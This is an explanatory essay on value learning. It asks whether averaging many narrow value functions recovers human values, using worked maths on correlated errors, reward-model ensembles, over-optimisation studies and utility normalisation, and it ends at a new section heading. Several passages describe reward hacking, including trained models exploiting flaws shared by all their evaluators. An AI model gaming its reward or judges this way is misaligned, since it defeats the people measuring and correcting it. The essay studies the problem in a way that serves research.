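# Whether human values can be recovered by averaging many narrow judgements, and what happens when the world those judgements were made for changes

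## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Value learning is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Its researchers want a machine to learn a model of human values from evidence (what people choose, what they say about particular cases), since nobody has managed to write those values down. A value function is a rule that scores options. One proposal is to collect many value functions, each suited to one kind of situation, and combine them into a single function. Every rule will contain mistakes, but the hope is that with enough rules the mistakes cancel out. The main objection is that people form all these rules in a world with today's technology and institutions, so the rules could share a mistake that averaging can't remove.

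The idea is appealing because single formulas do so badly. A machine could work out people's attitude to almost anything if they valued things strictly in proportion to the pleasure and pain in them, but they also care about other things. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) lists freedom of speech, burgers, the survival of the tiger and whether Liverpool score, among others. He reports that AI safety researchers widely assume this complexity, but he thinks it is shallower than it looks because many of these values are means to more basic ones. Still, a designer who writes a utility function by hand has to provide for all kinds of exceptions and combinations, a difficulty that *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) raises against utility functions in general.

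People do much better with particular cases. Most people think it is fine to leave a party early, and most of them also know, without needing a theory, that it is not fine to leave their sister's bachelorette party early. A narrow judgement is a single evaluation like this, made in a particular context. An ad hoc value function is a rule that summarises many narrow judgements about one kind of situation and is not meant to hold elsewhere, such as a hospital's scheme for ranking patients on a waiting list. Machines already learn some of these functions well. De Font-Reaulx notes that Spotify uses correlations across its users to predict what a listener will think of bands they have never heard.

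In the strongest version of the proposal, ad hoc value functions are easy to learn, and the people whose judgements they summarise can check them. Each function is wrong in its own way, so combining enough of them cancels out what is peculiar to each and leaves what they have in common, which is presumably the values behind them.

A bit of notation helps to show what the combination has to do. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models human value as one function over states of the world,

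$$f(x) = U(L_1(x), \dots, L_n(x)),$$

where each attribute $L_i$ measures something people care about and $U$ increases in every attribute. An ad hoc function can depart from $f$ by leaving attributes out, or by having all of them and trading them off at the wrong rate. The waiting-list scheme might ignore how far patients have to travel. Another function, from another setting, might supply the missing attribute. That is a matter of coverage, and it differs from the cancelling of errors, which requires several functions that score the same situation. For a situation that none of the functions covers, there is nothing to average.

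No single author seems to have proposed exactly this, and it combines ideas that are easier to find separately. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to a full statement, though it describes the idea in order to question it. The method it discusses is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what they are trying to maximise. The hope is that a program that does this on enough tasks will begin to form an idea of a more general human utility function.

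The idea of weighing many functions at once goes back at least to Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. He argued that an agent built to maximise reward would often work at cross-purposes to people, and proposed instead an agent that starts out not knowing its utility function (the function that gives every outcome a number) and learns it from whatever its designers specify as evidence. Such an agent keeps a pool of candidate functions $U_i$ and picks the action with the highest weighted average:

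$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i P(U_i \mid \text{evidence}) \; \mathbb{E}[U_i \mid a].$$

Suppose the agent gives candidate A a probability of 0.7 and candidate B 0.3. A bold action scores 10 under A and −40 under B, which averages to −5. A cautious action scores 4 under both. The agent takes the cautious action, even though the bold one scores higher under the likelier candidate. One attraction of pooling is that a single confident mistake does less damage.

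However, each utility function in Dewey's pool is a candidate for the whole of what people want, so at most one is right, and each function's weight is the probability that it is the right one. Ad hoc value functions are different, since a rule for scheduling meetings and a rule for ranking patients can both be correct. Their weights would have to mean something else, perhaps how relevant each rule is to the case at hand, and Dewey's agent has no method for setting weights of that kind. *Desiderata for a model of human values* (Sotala, 2015) makes a more basic objection, that the weighted pool comes with no criterion for judging whether any utility function in it is correct. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies when an agent that is still learning its values has a motive to steer what it learns. Armstrong's later scheme for synthesising a person's partial preferences is also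 related to the proposal.

Other weighted sums also depend on conditions. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* adds up reward functions that represent different ethical theories, weighting each by how strongly one believes the theory. This is straightforward only if the theories share a numerical scale. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi deals with several people instead of several theories. As *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* presents it, an agent can act efficiently for several people (nobody could gain without someone else losing) by maximising a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, provided they all agree on how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. People who made their judgements under different technologies may not agree on those likelihoods. The proposal also tends to merge the task of understanding one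 person's values with that of combining many people's, whereas Sotala would separate the two and start with the first.

### Reward, value and environment

The word "value" can be confusing here because it has a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. De Font-Reaulx's example of a flu vaccination is enough to define the terms. Miriam gets a flu shot because she wants to avoid the flu, not because she likes the shot itself.

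Her reward function scores what she wants for its own sake. Suppose having the flu scores −100 and everything else, including being vaccinated, scores 0. The environment consists of the facts that determine the results of her actions, such as which virus is going round and how well this year's vaccine works. The dynamics express those facts as the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. Let the chance of flu be 2% with the shot and 10% without.

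A value function, in the reinforcement learning sense, gives each state the total future reward that an agent can expect from it, given the environment and a way of acting. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, who goes on to define human values themselves in terms of the brain's value function, gives the intuition: a state has high value if one can reliably get from it to states with high reward. With $r$ for reward, $P$ for the dynamics and $\pi$ for the way of acting, and leaving out the usual discount on later rewards,

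$$V(s) = r(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) \, V(s').$$

For Miriam, being vaccinated has a value of 0.02 × (−100) = −2 and being unvaccinated a value of −10. The shot is worth 8 to her, though its reward is zero. De Font-Reaulx writes this difference as an "impact" term, so that the worth of an outcome is its own reward plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

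If Miriam were immune anyway, the impact would be zero and the shot would be worth nothing, even though her reward function hadn't changed. The same would be true if the virus died out.

De Font-Reaulx objects that inverse reinforcement learning tends to mix these two things up. A program that sees Miriam choose the shot may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It then misunderstands her psychology and can't infer from her choice that she wants to avoid the flu. A bare utility function has the same defect, because it can record that she prefers being vaccinated and that she prefers being well, but not that she prefers the first because of the second. An ad hoc value function is also a table of scores that leaves out such reasons. Nearly everyone's narrow judgements would include "vaccinated is better than unvaccinated", and averaging them would make a program very sure of it.

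### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Researchers distinguish ambitious from narrow value learning, a distinction that alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. The proposal amounts to reaching the ambitious kind by summing the narrow kind. An ambitious learner acquires a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could carry on pursuing the person's goals if they died tomorrow, and could rebuild the sort of civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared. A narrow learner acquires the subgoals and instrumental values that someone is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing another. It does not replace these with very different subgoals that might serve the person better in the long run.

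Christiano thinks the ambitious version is very hard. People answer even simple questions inconsistently, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and the learner would have to extrapolate to population ethics and unforeseen technologies. He also argues that the narrow approach is more powerful than it first appears.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, draws the line somewhat differently. In *What is ambitious value learning?* he treats the ambitious kind as a way to define the behaviour we would want from an AI system, and sets aside the problem of producing that behaviour. The learner extracts an explicit utility function from human behaviour. Shah assumes it has unlimited computing power and data, and can even put a person into any simulated situation, with false memories, and watch what they do. In *What is narrow value learning?* he defines the narrow kind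 by how the system behaves. It does what we want in some domain, but isn't expected to do so in novel circumstances. A program that imitates its supervisor qualifies, even if it has no internal representation of a preference.

A commenter on Shah's essay pointed out that his definition of narrow value learning includes such imitators, while Christiano's excludes them because it requires the system to learn goals. Shah agreed that the definitions differ but thought they referred to the same thing, since a good enough imitator would need to learn the instrumental goals anyway. He also treats narrowness as a matter of degree. A system that knows what food someone likes is very narrow, and one that helps them with their life goals is much less so. One that behaves well on every possible input would amount to ambitious value learning plus some way of acting on the values learned.

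The difference matters more for the proposal than that exchange suggests. The proposal has to sum functions, so an imitator with no scores inside it is not much use, and something closer to Christiano's version is needed. But his narrow learner acquires largely instrumental values, which are means to something else in a particular environment. Someone who wants a Tuesday appointment, for example, stops wanting it if an email will settle the matter. Adding up many such wishes gives a detailed record of what people pursue under present conditions, which may or may not be enough to identify their underlying ends. Shah's sliding scale does not solve this problem, because adding another function from a familiar domain need not bring evidence about unfamiliar situations, as widening a domain to include them does.

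### Estimating values or constructing them

Suppose the combining works and a single function comes out. It is still unclear what that function is supposed to be.

On one reading, the average is an estimate of values people already have. Each narrow judgement measures those values imperfectly, and the average measures them better. Much of the field takes something like this for granted. Li (2026) observes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that value alignment strategies tend to assume that preferences are concrete manifestations of values, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* openly starts from the assumption that human preferences exist. This reading does not require people to know their own values. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* argues that we carry a best guess about them and revise it on evidence, as when someone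 gets a thing they wanted and finds it disappointing. If people can be wrong about their values, there must be a fact about what those values are.

On the other reading, no fixed values exist for the average to approximate, and the procedure itself constructs what counts as the person's values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as constructed and some values as incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) reaches a similar view through engineering. It in effect defines a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique returns for them in their current cognitive state. The technique may return a different function when that state changes, and the paper gives reasons to doubt that one true function underlies them all.

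In the discussion under his essay, Shah replied to this kind of doubt that one could in principle rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a utility function that makes it optimal. That function would be the target, however inconsistent people are in practice. A commenter answered that the ranking would itself consist of difficult judgement calls, made by a standard that nobody can properly describe. I find this objection hard to answer, but it shows only that we have no independent access to the standard, not that the standard doesn't exist.

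The choice of reading determines what would count as success. An estimate can be more or less accurate, so one can ask how large its error is and whether the combined functions share it. A construction has no error of that sort, so one would ask instead whether the people concerned accept the result, and whether taking the same judgements in another order would have produced a different one. Sotala suspects that the order might matter, because resolving one moral dilemma can weaken the intuitions on the losing side, which then count for less in the next. Freezing the answer also has a disadvantage. London and Mohseni (2025) find that in models of bargaining, agents who refine their preferences do better than agents who simply maximise their initial ones, and that all parties tend to gain. This result concerns model agents, so it is little evidence of how much real people's values change.

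Probably neither reading holds in every case. Almost nobody wants a scorpion in the bedroom, and that looks as much like a fact we could measure as anything in this area does, but there doesn't appear to be a similar fact about how many people there should be in a thousand years.

### Two senses of contingency

Writers on alignment also call human values "contingent", which can mean two things. One is that a judgement can depend on the state of the world. Miriam's judgement about the flu shot depends on facts about viruses and vaccines, which could change while her ends stay the same. Similarly, once it became clear that the lead in petrol was damaging children's brains, legislators with quite different political outlooks could agree to act, because none of them had wanted that harm.

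The petrol example comes from *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The title refers to their separate claim that humans might have ended up with entirely different goals. On their account, which they admit is oversimplified, empathy arose because our ancestors predicted other primates by using their own brains as a template, and pretending to be another primate affected what they themselves felt. Aliens that evolved differently might cooperate well without feeling empathy. Human values also depend on accidents of culture, such as the part Christian universalism played in ending slavery.

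Our values might have been different if our evolution or culture had been different, but that is no objection to averaging narrow judgements. The proposal aims to recover the values people in fact have, however accidental their origin. That origin may still matter for alignment more broadly. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, hold that no approach to alignment is complete unless it can handle arguments that use the evolutionary history of our values to recommend drastic revisions to them. But summed judgements are a problem even for someone entirely content with the ends evolution left us, because Miriam's preference for the shot, and everyone else's, would remain in the average after the virus had gone.

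## What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose narrow judgements do estimate something, so that every option has a true score and each ad hoc value function misses it by some amount. How much averaging helps then depends on how the functions' errors are related. Take $n$ functions that all score the same class of options, and split the error that function $i$ makes on an option into three parts:

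$$e_i = b + c + u_i.$$

The bias $b$ is the amount by which all the functions overrate this class of options on average. The part $c$ is also shared by all of them, but it varies from option to option and averages zero. The part $u_i$ is specific to function $i$. If each function's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two functions have correlation $\rho$, then $c$ has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and $u_i$ has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$.

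Averaging leaves $b$ and $c$ as they were, since every function contains them. Only the individual parts shrink, because the mean of $n$ unrelated quantities has one $n$th of their variance. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

$$b^2 + \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If $b = 0.5$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.2$, a single function has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.25. Averaging ten functions reduces the error to 0.53, and averaging a thousand reduces it to about 0.451. Averaging can't bring it below 0.45, so the first ten functions achieve 90% of the possible reduction.

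Averaging $n$ correlated functions reduces the variance as much as averaging $n / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent ones would. The formula comes from survey statistics, and Afrin and Shihab (2026) apply it to groups of AI judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. With $\rho = 0.2$, ten functions are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand to slightly less than five. Averaging does not reduce $b$, even if the functions are independent.

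People judging in the same society at the same time are likely to share a good deal of $b$. Most drivers, garage owners and transport ministers would presumably have scored leaded petrol too highly before its harm was widely known. Averaging would have removed some of their disagreement about other things, such as how much a smooth engine is worth, but it would have left the error they shared because nearly all of them were missing the same fact. Common schooling, prices and technology can also lead people to share errors.

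Studying the functions more closely cannot reveal the shared error either. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that adding any quantity that averages zero to the true scores, and subtracting it from every function's error, leaves all the observed scores unchanged. The data therefore fit both versions of the truth equally well. In the example above, the functions would disagree with one another by about 0.8 (the variance of their individual parts) whether $b$ was 0, 0.5 or 50. Close agreement between functions shows that their individual errors are small, but all of them could still be badly wrong.

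Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, depends on the same condition. If each juror is more likely than not to reach the right verdict, and their verdicts are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. When each juror is right 60% of the time, a jury of 101 is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose one case in five depends on a forged document. Each juror is right in 65% of ordinary cases and 40% of forgery cases, so each is still right 60% of the time overall. A very large jury gets nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the forgery cases wrong, and therefore does worse than a single juror on the latter. It is right about 80% of the time overall, and adding more jurors can't improve on that.

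### Choosing by the average

An error of 0.45 might be tolerable if we only wanted the average to describe what people value. But an AI system would use it to choose between options, and that changes which errors matter. Suppose an averaged function scores a thousand options. It correctly scores 995 of them between 0 and 10, but gives a 12 to five that are worth nothing. A system that picks the highest score will always choose one of those five, whereas picking at random would do so only once in 200 tries on average.

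Shared error doesn't change the ranking if the functions overrate every option by the same amount, so the system still chooses correctly. The bias $b$ matters only when the system compares classes of options with different biases, such as leaded and unleaded petrol, while the varying part $c$ matters even within a class.

Afrin and Shihab put a ceiling on the damage. Suppose a system draws $K$ options and takes the one with the highest average score, and suppose very large errors are no more common than they would be under a bell curve. Then the average overrates the chosen option, in expectation, by at most

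$$b + \sqrt{2v\ln K}, \qquad v = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With a thousand options and the numbers used above, the second term is about 3.7 for a single function and 1.7 for the average of a thousand functions. If the thousand functions had independent errors, it would be only 0.12. Averaging therefore helps when errors are correlated, but much less than it would if they were independent. The term for a thousand functions also rises slowly with the number of options, reaching about 2.4 for a million.

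This result is fairly reassuring, but it assumes that the options come from a distribution on which the errors have a known size. A system in training instead moves towards whatever scored well before, and it may arrive at options unlike any that people had in mind when they made their judgements. Both $b$ and $\rho$ could be much larger for those options. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that react to earlier scores, provided the errors stay equally well behaved at every step, but they say this condition can fail when a system keeps training against its evaluators.

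Researchers call the resulting failure reward hacking, or over-optimisation: the score goes on rising while the thing it stands for gets worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when it is possible at all. They take an environment, a set of policies (ways of acting) and two reward functions, and write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under each. The pair is hackable if some change of policy improves one total and worsens the other:

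$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy (a stand-in for the true reward) that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it alone.

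That proviso is crucial. If the robot can choose the probability with which it cleans each room, it can raise the attic from 50% to 60% and drop the kitchen from 100% to zero. The proxy then rises by 0.1, but the true reward falls by 0.9. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. If the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes every small variation on some policy, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or if one ranks every policy equally. This open-set condition holds for the set of all policies and for the set of all nearly optimal ones. It fails for any finite set, such as the policies that never randomise. For finite sets, they prove that there is always an unhackable proxy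 that neither ranks every policy equally nor is equivalent to the true reward, though not necessarily one that anybody would think of using.

The paper applies the theorem to a reward for a narrow task that serves as a proxy for broad human values, and concludes that this proxy will invariably be hackable. An average of narrow rewards is still a single reward function, so the theorem applies to it as well. To avoid being hackable, the average would have to rank policies exactly as people's true values do.

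But the definition is very strict, since one misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss. The pair may also be one that no training process would find. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, but that a policy that did so would still count against the proxy, because it would score badly on dishes and well on human values. They add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The theorem is good evidence that averaging can't make a proxy perfectly safe, but it doesn't show how much harm a nearly correct average would do.

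*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy reward is close enough to the true reward on average, the gains from training on the proxy carry over to the true reward. The paper uses this result to explain why averaging several proxies reduces reward hacking. But the proof measures closeness on the outputs of the model before that training, so mistakes about outputs that the model rarely produces barely affect the measurement. And averaging helps only to the extent that the proxies' errors cancel.

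### Ensembles of reward models

The best practical evidence comes from reward models, which are networks that learn from people's choices between pairs of outputs to predict which output they would prefer. Developers use a reward model's scores to train a language model. An ensemble of reward models is a small version of the proposal, except that its members usually all score the same kind of task, which ought to make it easier to observe errors cancelling.

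Early results were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and they trained an ensemble of five much smaller reward models on those labels. In some runs they first flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate the rate at which human raters disagree. They then optimised a language model's answers against the ensemble, for instance by generating up to 12,500 answers and keeping the one with the best score, and used the gold model to score the selected answers.

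Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the members' scores still led to over-optimisation. Two more cautious rules avoided it, one by taking the lowest score any member gave and the other by subtracting a penalty when members disagreed. When Coste and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of picking the best of many answers, even the cautious rules needed a small additional penalty for drifting from the original model.

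The five models' errors were not independent, since the models shared their training data and a pretrained model and differed only in random seed (the random numbers that set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data). But the design also favoured ensembles, because the flipped labels had no common direction, unlike the mistakes of people who all lack the same fact. Taking the lowest score protects against an overrated answer only if at least one member doesn't overrate it, and a disagreement penalty doesn't catch an error that every member makes. Performance differed little between four members and five, as it would if errors were correlated, but independent errors also bring diminishing returns, so this is weak evidence of correlation.

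A variation on this design suggests that the members need to differ only slightly to provide the benefit. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with one model that had three scoring layers on a common base. Both over-optimised less than a single model with one scoring layer, and they ended with similar gold scores. Much of the error that ensembling removed may have been noise in the last layer, which is the easiest kind to remove.

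Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference labels for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed about the outputs that optimisation selected. On both tasks with human preference labels, two reward models with different pretraining chose different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

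So these errors were correlated, but less so when the pretraining differed, and the ensembles with less correlated errors did better. On a summarisation task, the largest ensembles with different pretraining produced summaries that beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for the average single model. The judge in that comparison was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a general-purpose language model as judge, which confirmed that ensembles were better and detected more reward hacking.

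They then looked for errors that every member made. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers that were lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the source. When they trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and dropped their numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. In every case the ensemble shifted in the same direction as its members. Their explanation is that optimisation moves the outputs far from the cases the ensemble learned from. They argue that ensembles measure uncertainty well near those cases but badly far from them, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

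The two 2023 studies seem to conflict, since Coste and colleagues reported that cautious ensembles practically eliminated over-optimisation when picking the best of many answers. I give more weight to Eisenstein and colleagues, because human labels have a consistent slant that randomly flipping labels doesn't reproduce.

More recent work supports this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the verdicts of other language models, using school maths problems so that the true answers were known. The reward was smoother with several evaluators than with one. But accuracy rose at first and then fell while the evaluators' reward kept climbing, as had happened when the model was the only judge of its own answers. The model appeared to have found tricks that worked on all the evaluators.

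Afrin and Shihab measured the correlation. In one test they combined four reward models from three families and found that they were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.55. That may overstate the correlation, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error that all four models share. They also summarise a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli, who found that nine frontier models from seven families amounted to about two independent votes, so larger and more capable judges may not be much more independent.

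In a second test, on maths problems with known answers, they used up to five reward models to choose among 32 attempts by a weak language model. Using all five instead of one raised the rate of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The plain average of the five still chose a correct answer on only 10% of problems, although about 40% had one among the candidates. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores did reliably better. The improvement is modest for five times as many judges, though these are small models on one task.

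### What more varied judges could change

A defender of averaging can reply that these ensembles were hardly varied. Reward models trained on the same labels and the same kind of text are more like one person asked five times than like five people. More varied judges would lower $\rho$, and might lower $b$ too. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) relies on this idea. A model that rewards its own answers tends to reinforce its mistakes, so the method pools the answers of several different models and uses the pool as the standard. A mistake that only one model makes then has little support in the pool.

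The reply is right about $\rho$. Eisenstein and colleagues found that varying the pretraining helped more than varying the fine-tuning, and there is no reason to think that random seeds provide all the useful variety. But on their factual accuracy task, varying the pretraining brought almost no extra benefit, probably because the task rewarded short answers and every model learned this. If the error comes from the labels or the task, models that differ in other ways will all share it.

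Lowering $\rho$ also has a limited effect on its own. In the worked example, cutting it from 0.2 to 0.05 only reduces the floor from 0.45 to 0.30, because $b^2$ still contributes 0.25. Finding judges whose errors are opposed can't lower it much further, because the average correlation among $n$ judges can't be lower than $-1/(n-1)$, which is $-1$ for two judges but only about $-0.001$ for a thousand.

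New judges have to be wrong in a different direction to lower $b$. Suppose one group overrates some class of options by 0.5 and another underrates it by 0.3. An equal mixture overrates it by 0.1, and $b^2$ falls from 0.25 to 0.01. If the second group overrated it by 0.7 instead, adding them would raise $b^2$. Mixing people with opposed interests is therefore promising. Landlords and tenants probably misjudge rent control in opposite directions, so a mixture should do better than either group alone. Mixing professions or cultures may also help where the judges' profession or culture is what misleads them. Mixing doesn't remove a mistake that both groups make. Landlords and tenants would have been equally ignorant about leaded petrol, and a more varied sample of drivers would have been no better informed.

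For mistakes of that kind, the useful variety is in how people reach their judgements. Someone who has lived with a result has evidence that someone imagining it lacks, and a blood test provides a third kind of evidence. Judgements made in different environments could help for similar reasons. Afrin and Shihab similarly recommend checking AI judges against two outside standards that work in different ways, such as an exact test of correctness and a separate learned judge. If the two standards' errors are unrelated, the comparison shows how much error the AI judges share. This takes a lot of data even for maths. With 80 pairs of answers, their guarantee was valid but too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need around 100,000 pairs.

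Value judgements are harder still, because they have no exact test. When Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges as outside standards, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one judge must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

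## Combining judgements that conflict

Two functions can disagree even when both are accurate. For example, one might score the uses of a town's vacant plot by their effect on people's health and another by their effect on people's leisure, and the two might favour different buildings. Averaging treats the disagreement as noise, but the town needs to decide how much health matters compared with leisure.

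To combine such rules, a designer has to make them score the same options, put the scores on a common scale, give each rule a weight, and choose a way to combine the weighted scores into one. The first step is already difficult for ad hoc rules. A hospital's scheme for ranking patients, for example, has no score for a playground, so the designer has to invent one or leave the scheme out.

The scale is a problem because utility functions have no fixed units. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* points out that adding two of them is ill-defined, because multiplying all of a function's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change any choice the function recommends. Suppose a doctor's surgery can open on weekday evenings or on Sundays. A function for patients' convenience gives evenings 3 and Sundays 5, and a function for staff welfare gives evenings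 4 and Sundays 3. Sundays win by 8 to 7. Multiplying the staff scores by ten doesn't change what is good for the staff, but evenings now win by 43 to 35. The multiplier acts as a weight, so the weights aren't settled until the designer fixes the scale.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* lists several ways to put utility functions on a common scale. Min-max normalisation rescales each function so that the gap between its best and worst outcomes is 1. Mean-max normalisation does the same for the gap between the best and average outcomes. Other methods set the variance of the scores, or the mean difference between them, to 1.

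These methods can give different answers. Suppose the town scores four uses of the plot, including a clinic with a small garden.

| | Clinic | Playground | Park | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leisure | 2 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Both functions run from 0 to 10, so min-max scales them equally and the clinic beats the playground by 12 to 10. Mean-max divides the health scores by 7.5 (the best score, 10, minus the average, 2.5) and the leisure scores by only 4.75, so the playground wins by 2.11 to 1.75. If the council adds four more car park designs that score zero on both functions, the averages fall and the clinic wins again, by 1.41 to 1.36.

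Each method also has a theoretical weakness. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets min-max as the utility one would give up to take a decision away from an enemy who wants the exact opposite. It isn't clear why the worst imaginable outcome should matter so much, and *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests that this may invite extortion. Min-max also rewards exaggeration when different people supply the functions, because someone can score everything they like at 1 and everything else at 0. Fixing the variance discourages this. Mean-max compares the best policy with a random one instead of the worst outcome, but *Best utility normalisation method to date?* objects that nobody has a clear definition of a random policy. The extra car parks are an example of this problem.

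If a designer replaces scores with rankings, which have no units, a majority vote across contexts can still fail to produce a best option, even when each ranking is orderly by itself. Suppose someone ranks three jobs A, B, C at work; B, C, A at home; and C, A, B on holiday. Two of the three contexts favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so no job wins by majority. A system that always switched to whichever job most contexts favoured over its current choice would cycle through all three indefinitely.

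Voting theory offers many rules that do produce a winner. *Policy Aggregation* adapts several of them to reward functions by measuring volumes, which are roughly the share of all possible patterns of behaviour that someone ranks below a given one. This removes the need for a common unit, but the designer still makes a decision about scale by counting equal volumes equally.

### Limits of the weighted sum

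The main argument for adding weighted scores is Harsanyi's theorem. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies a version of it to objectives that may belong to one person or several. Suppose each objective is coherent, the combination is coherent, and the combination is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. Then the combined value must be a weighted sum of the objectives, with the same weights in every situation. Pitis shows that this conclusion causes problems when the objectives discount the future at different rates.

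Suppose someone can either work or play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5, and each day of delay halves the value of future play. Work gives a reward of 0.3, and each day of delay takes only a tenth off the value of future work. If the person adds the two objectives together, playing for ever is worth 1.0 and working for ever is worth 3.0. Playing today and working ever after is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.2, which is the best plan available. But when they recalculate each day, the best plan is always to play that day and start work the next. They end up playing for ever, which they rated the worst of the three plans.

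Pitis proves that no way of combining objectives can satisfy the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem, allow each objective its own discount rate, give every objective some influence, and also make today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's. The solution is to let the weights depend on what has happened so far. At each step, each objective's weight is multiplied by that objective's discount factor. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.70, whereas another day of play followed by work is worth 2.68, so the person works. The program needs to track only one extra number per objective.

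Ad hoc functions are likely to run into this problem because their time horizons differ, from a few days for a rule about planning a weekend to decades for a rule about pensions. The solution also has the drawback of binding all later days to the first day's plan. Pitis argues that a generation should not have to carry out its ancestors' preferences, and suggests letting the old weights fade gradually. In a version of the example where the person slowly comes to value occasional play, a fairly slow fade gives the first day's planner 3.105 out of a possible 3.200 and still lets the later preferences take over.

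A sum also allows a large gain in one respect to make up for a disaster in another. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, propose bending each score before adding it:

$$U = \sum_i f(c_i x_i), \qquad f(z) = \begin{cases} \ln(z+1) & \text{if } z > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-z} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on objective $i$ and $c_i$ sets its scale. The transformation gives less weight to each additional gain and more to each additional loss. Suppose one option scores 5 on one objective and −3 on another, and a second scores 1 and 0. A plain sum gives totals of 2 and 1, which favours the first option. After the transformation the totals are about −17.3 and 0.7, which favours the second. A stricter rule, maximin, would choose the option whose lowest score is highest. Smith and colleagues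 think this would be too rigid with dozens of objectives, because nearly every action is bad for at least one of them and the system would usually do nothing.

In tests on four small grid worlds, each with only two objectives (such as delivering bottles and not leaving broken ones behind), an agent using this formula learned faster than one using an earlier method with fixed thresholds. But the formula makes the problem of scale worse. Dividing every score by 100 doesn't change which option has the higher plain sum, but with this formula it reverses the result (0.018 to 0.010 in favour of the first option), because the curve is almost straight near zero. The designer therefore has to decide the absolute size of the scores and where zero lies, as well as how the functions compare with each other.

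### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

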